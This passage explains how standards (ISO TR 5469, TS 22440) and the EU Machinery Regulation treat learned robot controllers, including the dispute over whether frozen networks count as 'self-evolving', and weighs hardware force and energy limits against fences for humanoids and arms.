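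TR 5469 describes several structures for limiting what a learned component can do. A detection mechanism can switch to another system when the component becomes unreliable, as NVIDIA's monitor does. A supervision function can keep behaviour within safe limits, and redundant components can use different designs. TR 5469 also warns that continued learning undermines verification, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

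The successor, TS 22440, is to turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Most learned robots today fall into the second category. The third part is a collection of examples, and comments on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Agility, which contributes to TS 22440, wants developers to measure how well AI detects its own failures and to keep monitoring it after installation.

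### EU rules on self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation takes a stricter approach when machine learning ensures a safety function. Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" among the products that a notified body must always assess. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. These safety components can consist entirely of software. If such a system is built into a machine, it must also be assessed, but the assessment covers only that system.

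The rule does not subject every learning robot to outside assessment. In the example cell, a conventional safety controller ensures the safety functions, so the learned arm controller does not trigger the rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a humanoid that relies on a learned balance controller to sit down safely. If sitting down is part of the protective stop, there is a good argument that the balance controller helps ensure a safety function and therefore needs outside assessment.

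For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, Annex III requires records of safety-related decisions. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety.

The limit on movement space covers a hazard that anti-tampering rules miss. If the manufacturer sets the boundary at the fence and applies the limit to whatever the arm is holding, a bar that swings out through the trolley opening breaks the rule, even though the arm never touched the interlock. The manufacturer still has to enforce the limit. Safety-rated joint limits can confine a bolted arm, but they don't account for the length of a bar it is holding, and they cannot keep a humanoid from falling across a painted line.

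A network is harder to correct than a written program because it has no single faulty rule to change. Retraining may fix one error and introduce another, so a manufacturer may need to keep an earlier version or add an outer limit that takes effect immediately.

The Regulation's rules on stopping also apply to walking robots. A machine must normally cut power to its motors once it has stopped. If operation requires the power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, which is a reason to have the robot sit down under control rather than fall immediately.

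A company that retrains a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan the change and the change creates or increases a risk that calls for new safeguards affecting the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable. A new walking policy that makes the robot fall more often could meet this test.

### Whether a frozen network counts

Most networks stop learning before a robot enters service, and the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers these frozen networks. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the risk comes from behaviour that training produced. Intertek explicitly includes reinforcement learning with fixed parameters. INRS, France's workplace safety institute, does not distinguish frozen networks from those that keep learning, and in one publication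 it equates the term with artificial intelligence.

The Regulation's criteria for requiring a notified body give this reading some support. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies, and both apply to a person detector that no longer learns. Annex I also refers to behaviour "using machine learning approaches" without requiring the learning to continue after sale.

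One argument for the narrower reading is that a network whose parameters never change does not evolve in the ordinary sense, and it can be made to produce the same output every time it gets the same input. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life through the intended evolution of its behaviour, which makes most sense for a machine that keeps changing. If any trained model counted, the word "self-evolving" would add little to "machine learning".

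The narrower reading fits the wording better, but the reasons for outside assessment support the broader one, because a detector that never learned to recognise a crouching worker is dangerous whether or not its parameters are frozen. Intertek sells assessment services and gains from the broader reading, although this does not make its argument wrong.

The dispute matters most for a detector that a robot manufacturer builds into its own machine, because the narrower reading could let that manufacturer assess it without a notified body. It matters less for a detector sold separately. Devices that detect people are already in the second group of Annex I, where manufacturers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such a standard for learned detectors, their manufacturers need a notified body under either reading.

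### A hardware limit beneath the learned layer

One reply to these difficulties is to use simple hardware to keep the robot's force, speed or energy harmless, so that the network does not have to be trustworthy. A small motor or a fixed mechanical stop limits the robot under any policy, and no password can change that limit. Defeating the interlock also matters less, because the robot cannot seriously hurt a person who walks in unnoticed.

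The reply is strongest for light arms on fixed bases that handle blunt objects. A moving part's kinetic energy is ½mv², so cutting its speed to a quarter cuts its energy to a sixteenth. A part with an effective mass of 10 kilograms has 5 joules at 1 metre per second and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The reply also works well for low, light robots. A 15-kilogram robot dog that drops 30 centimetres when it loses power releases 44 joules, less than a tenth of the energy in the humanoid's fall. Wheeled robots that stay upright without power avoid the problem of falling.

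The lost output depends on whether the speed limit applies permanently. Suppose the arm in the example cell needs ten seconds per part and moves for eight of them. At a quarter of the speed, each part takes 34 seconds and hourly output drops from 360 parts to 106, a loss of 71%. If the limit applies only when someone is near, and someone is near 10% of the time, average output is about 335 parts an hour, a loss of 7%.

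The cheaper option, however, needs a detector to switch the limit on. In a fixed cell, this can be an ordinary laser scanner, which needs no learned perception. But a walking robot tilts as it moves. If its scanner sits 20 centimetres above the floor and tips forward by three degrees, the beam hits the floor less than four metres away. Developers may therefore prefer cameras and neural networks, but the limit is then only as reliable as the network that switches it on.

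For a full-size humanoid, limits can make the arms safer but not the fall. Weaker leg motors may even cause falls, because recovering from a push requires a fast, forceful step. A lighter and shorter robot would do less damage, but its useful load would also be smaller. At 30 kilograms and 1.2 metres, the energy in the stiff fall drops from 584 joules to 177. Commercial pressure is towards heavier loads, and Digit 5 raises the carrying capacity from about 16 kilograms to 23.

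A fence works for a robot of any weight, but it takes up floor space. Claims Journal quotes an Agility executive who considers it impossible to surround each of 150 warehouse robots with a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres in total. Companies with many large humanoids therefore most want to remove the fence, but no simple hardware limit can yet replace it for robots of that size.
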